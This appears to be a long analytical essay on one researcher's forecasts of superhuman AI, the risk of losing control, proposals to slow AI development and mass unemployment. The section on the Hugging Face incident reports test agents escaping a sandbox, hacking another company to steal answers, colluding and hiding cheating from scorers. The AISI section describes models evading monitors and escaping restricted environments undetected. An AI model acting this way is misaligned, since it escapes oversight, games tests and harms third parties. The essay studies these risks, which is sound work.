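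Comparing medians can make a disagreement look larger than it is. When Kokotajlo and Erdil both considered whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%. They seem much further apart if one compares Erdil's date of 2040 with Kokotajlo's expectation of superintelligence in 2027. Someone who thinks such AI will probably take more than a decade can still think there is a serious chance it arrives within two years.

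The choice of milestone probably accounts for several years of the gap, but no one can calculate its exact share without medians from the same people for both milestones. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree about when the same milestone will arrive. They disagree mainly about whether AI is causing the acceleration and whether progress in AI research will carry over to other fields, and the public evidence doesn't settle either question.

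The end of 2027 is therefore better supported as a real possibility than as the expected date. Erdil's 20% covers an extra year, so his figure for Lin's date must be lower, while the AI Futures Project's range extends well above 50%. Lin's call for urgency requires only a substantial chance that time is short, which even Erdil, the more skeptical of the two, accepts.

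## The chance that humans lose control

Lin doubts that people can count on controlling superhuman AI, which makes an early date for it matter much more. In the interview, he put the probability that AI takes over at below 50% and the probability that it eventually removes humanity "from the equation" at around 20%. The press reports give so little context for these figures that several quite different views of the future are consistent with them.

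### What the estimates refer to

The first figure is better documented than the second. Wilkins writes that when Lin was asked whether he expected AI to take over, he replied, "I think there's less than a 50 percent chance of AI taking over." Lin may have meant little more than "no". The figure is an upper limit, so his actual estimate could be 45% or 10%.

Free Press Journal gives the 20% figure in a paraphrase, while Wilkins and 凤凰网 don't mention it. Free Press Journal also describes the outcome inconsistently. The body of the article says AI removes humanity from the equation, which could mean that people die, but the summary at the top says AI "sidelines" humanity, which means they are still alive.

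Lin didn't consider extinction particularly likely and gave no number for it. Free Press Journal used the phrase "direct human extinction", so he may have meant only that AI probably won't set out to kill everyone. That reading doesn't rule out a slower decline, for example if machines gradually took the land and energy that people need.

People could survive a takeover, and extinction could happen without one, for instance if terrorists used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone. Loss of control is broader than takeover. People could also lose control by voluntarily handing decisions to machines until they no longer knew how to decide for themselves, or because millions of AI agents from different companies pursued conflicting goals and nobody could stop them.

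### The comparison with *WALL-E*

In *WALL-E*, the 2008 film that Lin used as a comparison, the last humans live on a spaceship where machines feed, carry and entertain them, and for centuries nobody objects. When the captain decides to return to Earth, the ship's autopilot refuses and confines him to his quarters. It is following a secret order that a human executive gave long before anyone on board was born.

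Most of this history looks like a gradual handover, with people leaving one task after another to machines because it is convenient. It becomes an obvious takeover only when the autopilot defies the captain, but the passengers had lost control long before that. They didn't know it because nobody had tried to change course.

A *WALL-E* world therefore counts as a takeover if the machines would refuse to give control back when people asked for it, however pleasant life may be. If they would give it back, people have only handed over control, even if they never ask for it again. Palisade's experiments test a very small version of this refusal by checking whether models let people switch them off.

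Free Press Journal doesn't report whether Lin would count a voluntary handover of control as a takeover. If he would, his figure of less than 50% covers more futures than the usual definition does. Takeovers and voluntary handovers also need different remedies. Safety researchers might detect an AI that would refuse to give control back, but testing the AI won't stop people from handing over control for the sake of comfort.

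### What the numbers imply together

Suppose AI can remove humanity from the equation only by taking over first. Then the 20% is part of the takeover figure, and dividing one by the other gives the chance of removal once a takeover has happened:

P(removal given takeover) = P(removal) / P(takeover) > 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40

On this reading, Lin thinks a takeover has more than a 40% chance of ending in removal. If he puts the chance of a takeover at 30%, the chance that it ends in removal rises to two in three. He couldn't put the chance of a takeover below 20% without contradicting himself. The part of his takeover estimate that doesn't involve removal is less than 30%, and it covers takeovers that leave people comfortable, as in *WALL-E*.

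If "removed" instead means sidelined, almost any takeover removes humanity, and the two numbers are estimates for nearly the same event. Lin's estimate for takeover would then be about 20%, and "less than a 50 percent chance" would be a loose description of that figure. If people can also be sidelined through a voluntary handover, some or all of the 20% may not involve a takeover, and the 40% minimum no longer holds.

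"Removed" seems more naturally read as sidelined than as dead. If it means dead, Lin gave extinction about one chance in five and also called it not particularly likely, which isn't contradictory but would be an oddly relaxed way to describe such a risk. Still, a paraphrase is weak evidence for either reading.

This vagueness also makes it hard to compare Lin's views with those of his colleagues. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which quotes a BBC report. Hubinger may well be more worried than Lin, because his figure is for a worse outcome than sidelining and has a ten-year limit, while Lin's "eventually" has no limit.

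### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and placed them in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the agents, without being told to, got out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to one of the tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems three days later and connected it to the attack the next day.

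METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat, although each was supposed to work alone. About 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

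Several details support Lin's concern. The Center for AI Safety later reported that some agents recognized they were going beyond their task and continued anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but did so because another agent gave it permission. OpenAI also found that its training had reinforced some of the cheating. One of its teams had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in July didn't know the extent of the problem.

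The agents were trying to pass a test, a much narrower goal than taking over the world. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They spent days trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. Greenblatt reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", though they tried to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

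OpenAI later tested how often a model would try to compromise computer systems during the same kind of evaluation. Using the instructions and software that come with its public ChatGPT models could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The company also concluded that its system for monitoring models' reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

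These results suggest that ordinary users face a much smaller risk than the incident alone implies. They are less reassuring about AI companies' internal work, where developers use their most capable models and sometimes remove safeguards on purpose. The agents' narrow motive is only partly reassuring, because they broke into another company's servers for a test score, and more capable agents could do far more damage for equally trivial reasons.

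OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed and added that it "might be the last one we get".

Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic checked its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organizations from supposedly sealed environments. The earliest case was in April. Meta also found cases. Before these discoveries, METR had documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

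### The UK institute's findings on monitoring

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported its own incident in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Agents in a hacking test took sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened its security and resumed most of the work around the end of September.

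On 2 December AISI published results on monitorability, the extent to which people or other AI systems can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One of these properties is that models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors can read it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the models AISI tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands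 of words.

This weakens one of the reassurances from the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's monitoring would have worked largely because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. If a future agent could plan a similar attack without writing anything down, such monitoring could rely only on the agent's actions.

AISI also tested monitors that see only actions. Researchers told models to try to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. However, it refused to try in 64% of all runs. It therefore got out unnoticed in about 16% of the total:

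(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

The refusals are among the more encouraging results, because the model declined to do something dangerous even when researchers asked it to. But the 45% figure is more useful for judging what a badly aligned model could do, since such a model might not refuse.

The test doesn't show how often models try to escape without being told to. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and that the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved".

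### Why the evidence doesn't give a number

The incidents and tests make it harder to dismiss Lin's concern, but nobody could calculate a 20% chance from them. An AI takeover would require several conditions, and the evidence covers only some of them. The table uses invented numbers to show the results of three people's different guesses about these conditions. Each guess assumes that the conditions above it have been met.

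| Condition | Optimist | Middle | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable of taking over | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| It pursues goals that would lead it to do so | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Oversight fails to stop it | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| People can't regain control afterwards | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| All four | 5% | 20% | 45% |

None of these guesses is absurd, but the results differ by a factor of nine. The Hugging Face incident bears mainly on the second and third conditions, and AISI's results bear mainly on the third. Both concern today's models, often with reduced safeguards. Even for these models, many monitoring methods are so new that their limits are "poorly understood", according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). Neither the incident nor AISI's results offer evidence on whether people could regain control from a superhuman AI, because none exists yet.

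Counting incidents isn't enough to estimate the chance that humans lose control. METR's 44 cases would be alarming out of a thousand tasks, but much less so out of a billion. Even an accurate rate would only measure how often today's agents misbehave, and most misbehavior is nothing like a takeover.

The evidence can still justify a change of mind. Suppose someone thinks an incident like the one at Hugging Face is twice as likely in a world heading for an AI takeover as in one that isn't. If they previously put the chance of takeover at 10%, they should now put it at about 18%. Someone who agrees but started at 1% should move to only about 2%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of about nine, mostly because they started far apart.

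Lin's 20% appears to be a personal judgment, since Free Press Journal reports no calculation behind it. The estimate is too rough to distinguish from 10% or 30%. Even a 5% chance would be a serious risk, because people might never be able to regain control.

### Whether the danger is AI or the people who use it

Some critics think this discussion is about the wrong danger. Werdmuller, for example, argues that the danger comes from people who deploy AI without understanding its limits or use it to devalue human work. On this view, an AI has only the power people give it. If someone connects an unreliable model to nuclear weapons, that person is responsible for the result, and talk of AI taking over distracts from the decision to connect it.

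The Hugging Face incident partly supports this. People at OpenAI chose to reduce the safeguards, left the monitoring off and failed to act on early signs. Better decisions would probably have prevented the attack. The gradual handover in *WALL-E* is also a human choice, at least until the machines refuse to reverse it.

But OpenAI's staff didn't choose to attack Hugging Face, and blaming them for poor precautions doesn't explain why the agents attacked it. If human carelessness were the only problem, careful organizations would be safe. AISI exists to study dangerous AI behavior, and its agents still acted against real people in ways it hadn't intended. Rules for the people who deploy AI could prevent some of these cases, but those people also need reliable ways to keep AI systems within their instructions, which nobody has yet.

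The objection is stronger as a point about priorities. Layoffs and misuse are already happening, while an AI takeover remains hypothetical, so a government with limited time might reasonably start with those harms. Lin's estimate of a 20% chance that humanity "eventually" loses its place is compatible with this view, since it doesn't make present harms any smaller.

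## Whether slowing down would make AI safer

A chance of losing control of AI is a reason to slow down only if a slower pace would reduce it. Free Press Journal gives Lin's argument for this in a single sentence. Written out in full, the argument makes four claims:

1. Competition leaves companies too little time for safety testing.
2. Companies with more time would use it to make AI safer.
3. That work would lower the chance that people lose control.
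4. Companies can slow down even though they compete.

Lin's argument needs all of his claims except the one about testing. Even a company that tests every release thoroughly may not know how to control much more capable models, and it could use extra time to learn how.

### Whether competition leaves too little time for testing

Frontier companies released models in quick succession in 2026. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Anthropic released new models about once a month. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) lists Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in August. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 by the end of September, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

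These intervals don't measure how long companies test each model, because a company can test several models at once and can start before training ends. Some releases also differ less than their names suggest. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. But short intervals limit what a company can learn from one model before it releases the next. If a problem takes two months to show up among users, a company releasing models at Google's autumn pace will have released about four more by then.

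Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model is better evidence. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and needed the delay to get there. No incident prompted the decision. By Anthropic's own account, then, its original schedule left too little time to meet that standard. The delay also shows that competition didn't force the company to keep its schedule.

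Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics brought this up again in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The company can still choose to pause, but rivals and regulators can't rely on it to do so as they could when it had committed to it. The change fits Lin's claim about competitive pressure, because a promise to stop alone puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when everyone else keeps going. It isn't evidence that Anthropic tested any particular model too little.

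Competition might also improve safety. Amodei warned in September that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom", but in the November sequel he also describes a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. This probably works best for practices that are easy to see and put a company at little disadvantage. It probably works less well for longer testing, which reduces a company's lead, and outsiders rarely know how long the tests took.

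### Whether companies would use the time for safety

Anthropic used its six-week delay to work on alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that the company moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. This is a favorable example because Anthropic chose the delay for this purpose. A company that slowed down only because a law required it might do the minimum and save its best ideas for later.

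A government could instead make companies prove that a model is safe before they go further. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on this because nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgment while the company pressed them to approve, so Westover expects that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. He compares the policy to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake at the edge.

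Lin's proposal avoids this difficulty, because limiting the pace of research doesn't require judging whether a model is safe. But a limit on pace wouldn't make anyone do safety work. A government would need a separate rule for that, such as a minimum share of computing power for safety research.

Safety researchers may also be unable to use the extra time well if they don't yet have the models they most need to study. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes this problem in a model of when to launch superintelligence. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because until then researchers can only study its predecessors. Once they have AGI, they can probe it and use it to speed up their own work. He therefore assumes that progress is very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another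 year, and slow after several more years. Under these assumptions, it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Lin wants companies to slow down now, before AGI exists.

Bostrom assumed these rates of progress rather than measuring them. His plan also requires a company to hold a finished, very powerful system without losing control of it, letting it be stolen or giving in to pressure to release it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also unreleased. Researchers still have plenty of work to do on current models, which cheat on tests and are becoming harder to monitor.

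A slowdown also fits Bostrom's point better than a pause, because researchers keep getting newer models instead of studying the same ones until the pause ends. At a quarter of the pace, they have four times as long with each generation. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith prefers roughly this kind of restraint, with new safety standards at every stage of development instead of one long stop after which the race resumes. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

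Pausing too early could also make a later pause politically harder. Bostrom warns that people may conclude the first pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Patel subtitled the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake," which makes a similar point. But waiting until everyone understands may mean waiting until the dangerous systems exist.

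### Whether the work would lower the risk

How much a delay lowers the risk depends on how fast safety research progresses, which nobody has measured. The table is based on Lin's 20% as the risk without a slowdown and on the assumption that each extra year of safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. The two delays come from the rough calculation for a quarter of the pace, with and without continued growth in computing power.

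| Share of remaining risk removed per year | Risk after an 8-month delay | Risk after a 3.4-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 19% | 17% |
| One fifth | 17% | 9% |
| One half | 13% | 2% |

If safety research is slow, even the longer delay achieves little. People who agree with Lin that the risk is 20% can therefore disagree about whether his proposal's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Several people who favor slowing down think it would take a long time to make AI safe. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. Larsen and Dean think their cap on computing power would gain a year, which is most likely too little to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. In July, in Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen described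 a plan to develop superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. By this standard, Lin's cut would be enough only if it slowed everything that drives AI progress and companies kept it up for years.

The alternative is to rely on AI to solve the problem quickly. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving one another. A slowdown would help here too because, as Carlsmith points out, the amount of time available still matters even if AI does nearly all the alignment research.

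A slowdown could also create risks later. If companies keep buying chips but aren't allowed to use them fully for training, they could train much larger models as soon as the limit ends. Researchers call this gap between what companies are doing and what they could quickly do an "overhang". AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* names two conditions for an overhang to cause a jump in progress. First, the limit has to end suddenly or companies have to find a way around it. Second, progress then has to be able to catch up most of the way to where it would have been without the limit.

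Governments could avoid a sudden end by raising the limit in steps. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they expected the slowdown to last. But shifting computing power from research to customers, as Larsen and Dean suggest, wouldn't remove the overhang, because a company could shift it back within days. Algorithms could also create an overhang if researchers keep finding better methods that nobody is allowed to use at scale. Bostrom adds that people would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate models that companies skipped. This objection is stronger against a pause than against Lin's slowdown, during which companies would keep building those models. Leicht makes the same distinction, calling it a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position, but comparing pacing to "flattening the curve".

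### Why each company may race

Even if every company would be better off in a slower industry, each may have a reason to race. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for the two companies, with A's score first. The scores count profit, market position and the risk of a catastrophe.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
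| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A scores 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A scores 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and score 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down doesn't solve it because each company scores higher by breaking the promise.

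With the other payoffs unchanged, racing against a rival that has slowed might be worth 2 instead of 4. This could happen if a company's leaders took more seriously the possibility that their own AI would cause a catastrophe, which would hurt them too, or if the government fined companies that race.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A now prefers to slow as well, since 3 is more than 2. Once both have slowed, neither gains by racing, so mutual restraint is stable even if nobody enforces it. But if B races, A still does better by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. What A should do depends on the probability p that B will slow. A expects 3p from slowing and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so slowing is better if

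p > 1/2

Coordinating a slowdown is harder with more companies. Suppose A has four rivals, thinks each is independently 80% likely to slow down, and believes that even one company racing would undo the benefit of slowing down. The chance that all four slow down is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so A races even though it thinks each rival will probably slow down.

Carlsmith gives a version for two countries, in which the scores come from the risk of human extinction. That risk is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, rushing too is better for you, because it lowers the risk and puts you in charge if people survive. If the other country holds back, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points. If a world led by your country is worth 100 to you and extinction is worth 0, then rushing alone is worth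 50, and mutual restraint is worth 90% of the value you put on a world that neither country dominates. Restraint is better if you value that world at more than about 56.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that the real incentives are this favorable. Someone who doesn't believe in the risk will race whatever others do, and won't want an agreement either. But Carlsmith argues that expecting a rival to race can be self-fulfilling, since it makes racing the right response.

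In December 2022 Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that societies had often held back valuable technologies, including human cloning and nuclear power, and that AI companies didn't necessarily face the incentives of an arms race. Many people who worried about AI at the time considered a slowdown hopeless or not worth discussing. Less than four years later, Anthropic's chief executive and many employees of frontier companies were asking for a slower pace.

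### Slowing down alone

A leading company can slow down without falling behind, but only until it has used up its lead. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

At a quarter of its normal pace, a company loses three quarters of a month of its lead every month. A three-month lead would last

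3 / (1 − 0.25) = 4 months

After that, other companies would be building the most capable models. If all US companies slowed down together, their lead over China would last 8 to 16 months, assuming Chinese developers kept their current pace.

A company that has lost the lead can also keep developing AI slowly. It would then have more resources for safety research that others could use, and rivals might find it easier to slow down. But this would do little about the risk from the rivals' models.

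Unilateral action is therefore a poor substitute for what Lin describes, though a good way to start. Anthropic seems to agree, at least about pauses. It dropped its own commitment to pause, but Scientific American reports that it wants the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models. That option needs rules that apply to everyone. A government can create such rules within its own country, and Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this. A regulator can approve or refuse a company's next step without building any AI itself, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without making them.

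### China and Christiano's proposal

The most common objection is that China would overtake a slower United States. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn partly from American ones. They can train models on the outputs of American models (distillation) and steal weights and research. With less advanced American work to copy, they would probably take longer than 8 to 16 months to catch up, though how much longer depends on how much they rely on that work.

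The reply works for a slowdown of a year or two, but not for a decade. For anything longer, Lifland thinks the US would need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the US could without losing. According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how soon superhuman AI will arrive but agree that the US should stop antagonizing China if it may need a global treaty. Carlsmith is more troubled by the trade-off, and thinks advocates of restraint have often been too unwilling to admit that restraint could help authoritarian governments gain lasting power.

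Christiano's proposed halt to algorithmic progress would last until companies can protect their weights and research secrets. Without that protection, Patel explains, China could steal superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. The American companies then couldn't slow down even if they saw their own models becoming dangerous. Häggström (2026) notes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that this adds to the pressure companies already face from racing one another. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the halt would also have to last until alignment is ready, which would make it much longer. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies proceed as fast as they can.

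Lin would cut research to a quarter, while Christiano would stop one part of it completely but let companies keep adding computing power. If software and computing power each drive roughly half of AI progress, Christiano's halt would cut the overall pace to about half. His halt also has a clearer end, because security experts can attack a company's systems and report whether they got in, while nobody can run a comparable test for alignment.

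Christiano's order of steps is also more convincing, because a company that slows down with poor security gives thieves more time to steal what it has. But a halt to algorithmic progress is hard to enforce, because a new method may be a short piece of code or an idea in a researcher's head. Companies would also have to agree on how much protection is enough against a foreign intelligence service.

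### Open-weight models and verification

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download and modify these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them. A slowdown among the frontier companies wouldn't bind these developers, who could reach the same capabilities later with fewer safeguards. The 2026 paper *The Closing Window* lists the release of catastrophically dangerous models, the spread of hardware and continued progress in algorithms among the events that could end governments' ability to restrain AI.

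Better algorithms are a problem because they reduce the computing power a latecomer needs. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader stopped completely, a developer with a tenth of its computing power would need 3.3 halvings to catch up, or a little over two years. One with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. The estimate has a range of 5 to 14 months per halving, so the two years could be anything from about one and a half to four. If the leader slowed to a quarter of its pace, the developer with a tenth of its computing power would take about three years.

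So open-weight models limit how long a slowdown can work, but they don't make it useless. Independent developers might also progress more slowly than these figures suggest, since a slowdown would leave them fewer new methods and model outputs to learn from. The time limit is also an argument for acting early, while training the most capable models still takes huge data centers that governments can find.

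Data centers also make verification possible. Carlsmith notes that very few companies are in the supply chain for the most advanced chips, including ASML, which makes the chipmaking machines, and TSMC, which makes the chips. Inspectors could count chips and check what they do, but they would have much more trouble finding a secret team that works on algorithms with a modest number of computers. To rule this out, a country would need surveillance so thorough that Carlsmith considers it frightening in itself.

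A country that wanted permission to go ahead would also have to show international inspectors its most sensitive research so they could judge whether the next step was safe. Some inspectors might pass that research on to a rival. Still, Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect. In the stag hunt above, each company only needs to think it more likely than not that the other is slowing down. Inspectors who catch most large violations could give it that much confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, there would also have to be penalties for racing, because each company gains by racing even when it is certain that the other has slowed.

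### Competition law

Rival companies that agreed to slow their research could break competition law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

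AI companies would say that an agreement to slow down protects the public. That may not be enough under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work.

But the law is an obstacle only to private agreements. Congress could order every company to slow down, or exempt safety agreements, and the companies would no longer be colluding. Each company can also slow down on its own after watching what others do. In a stag hunt that could be enough, though companies that announced their plans to influence one another would still run some legal risk. A coordinated slowdown therefore probably needs a government to take part, even if every company is willing.

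### The cost of delay

Slower research would also delay the benefits of AI. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to a risky operation for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

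(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom compares launching AI now with never launching it. When he also considers delaying launch for safety research, he finds that the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. It is short if the research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting gains little. It is longest when research is somewhat faster than in the very slow case. Old and seriously ill people have the most to lose from waiting.

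In his paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom warns that the paper doesn't on its own imply any policy. He also accepts that an anti-aging breakthrough without superintelligence could justify waiting much longer.

Carlsmith uses similar reasoning but reaches a conclusion closer to Lin's. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades, and that future generations deserve a lot of weight. If the risk starts at Lin's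 20%, safety research that removed a fifth of the remaining risk each year would lower it by four points in the first year, and the yearly reduction would stay above the death rate for eight years. Research that removed only a twentieth would lower it by one point in the first year, barely enough to justify the wait for people alive today.

Lin's slowdown would also delay fewer of AI's benefits than it seems to. Companies could keep selling their existing models and use computing power freed from research to serve more customers. Doctors and scientists haven't yet found all the uses for today's models. The main drawback would be a longer wait for systems that can do what no current model can.

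Some people fear that a delay would become permanent. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on enormous investment, which would collapse during a pause and be hard to restart. On this view, never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear baffling. She compares it to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

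Wolajacy's fear also conflicts with the worry about an overhang, since progress can't both collapse for good and leap forward when the limit ends. A collapse is more plausible after a full pause than at a quarter of the pace, because companies that only slowed down would still have research teams, customers and new models to sell. But investors who had paid for much faster growth might withdraw, and a company with large spending commitments could then struggle to fund even its slower research.

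## The prediction that nearly everyone becomes unemployable

Most headlines about the interview focused on jobs, although Lin raised the subject while answering a question about AI takeover. He put the chance of a takeover below 50%, then called the loss of everyone's jobs "the most predictable effect" of AI, so he is more confident that people will lose their jobs than that AI will take over.

### Lin's sequence and its timing

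*Who is Work For?* (2026), a blog essay by GOLIKEHELLMACHINE that argues against the prediction, quotes it at the greatest length. Lin predicted that people would lose their jobs, work briefly in a second occupation, and then depend on the state. He thought it very likely that nearly everyone would reach that last stage.

This differs from earlier automation because people would not stay long in a second occupation. When tractors replaced farm workers, many moved to factory and office jobs that tractors could not do. Lin expects AI to learn the second occupation too. If a translator takes two years to retrain as a paralegal and AI becomes good at paralegal work in one, the retraining will have been pointless. A third occupation helps only if people can learn it before AI does.

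Lin gave no date for the last step, and considered mass unemployment in 2027 very unlikely because companies would first need billions of better robots. 凤凰网 reports that he also mentioned automated factories and supporting facilities. Some coverage attached the date for superhuman AI to the end of work. Wilkins wrote "mere months", and Sakshi Post's *AI Could Make Humans Unemployable by 2027?* (2026) used the year in its headline but "eventually" in its summary. A photo caption in IBTimes UK used "within years".

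Billions of robots would take a long time to build. Companies have recently installed about half a million industrial robots a year. If robot makers started from that number in 2028 and doubled their output every year, they would have built three billion by mid-2040, nearly one for every person now in work. By then they would be making about two billion a year, more than twenty times the car industry's current output. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced three people, one billion would be enough, but that would bring the date forward by only a year and a half. Superhuman AI might shorten the wait by designing better factories, though people or machines would still have to build the mines and power plants to supply those factories.

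But a company doesn't need a robot to replace an accountant. If AI matched the best experts in office work and companies adopted it quickly, unemployment could become very high long before there were billions of robots. Lin's remark about 2027 is still reasonable, because he expects superhuman AI only at the very end of that year, but it gives office workers no reason to feel secure about 2028 or 2029.

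### The objection that jobs are not the same as work

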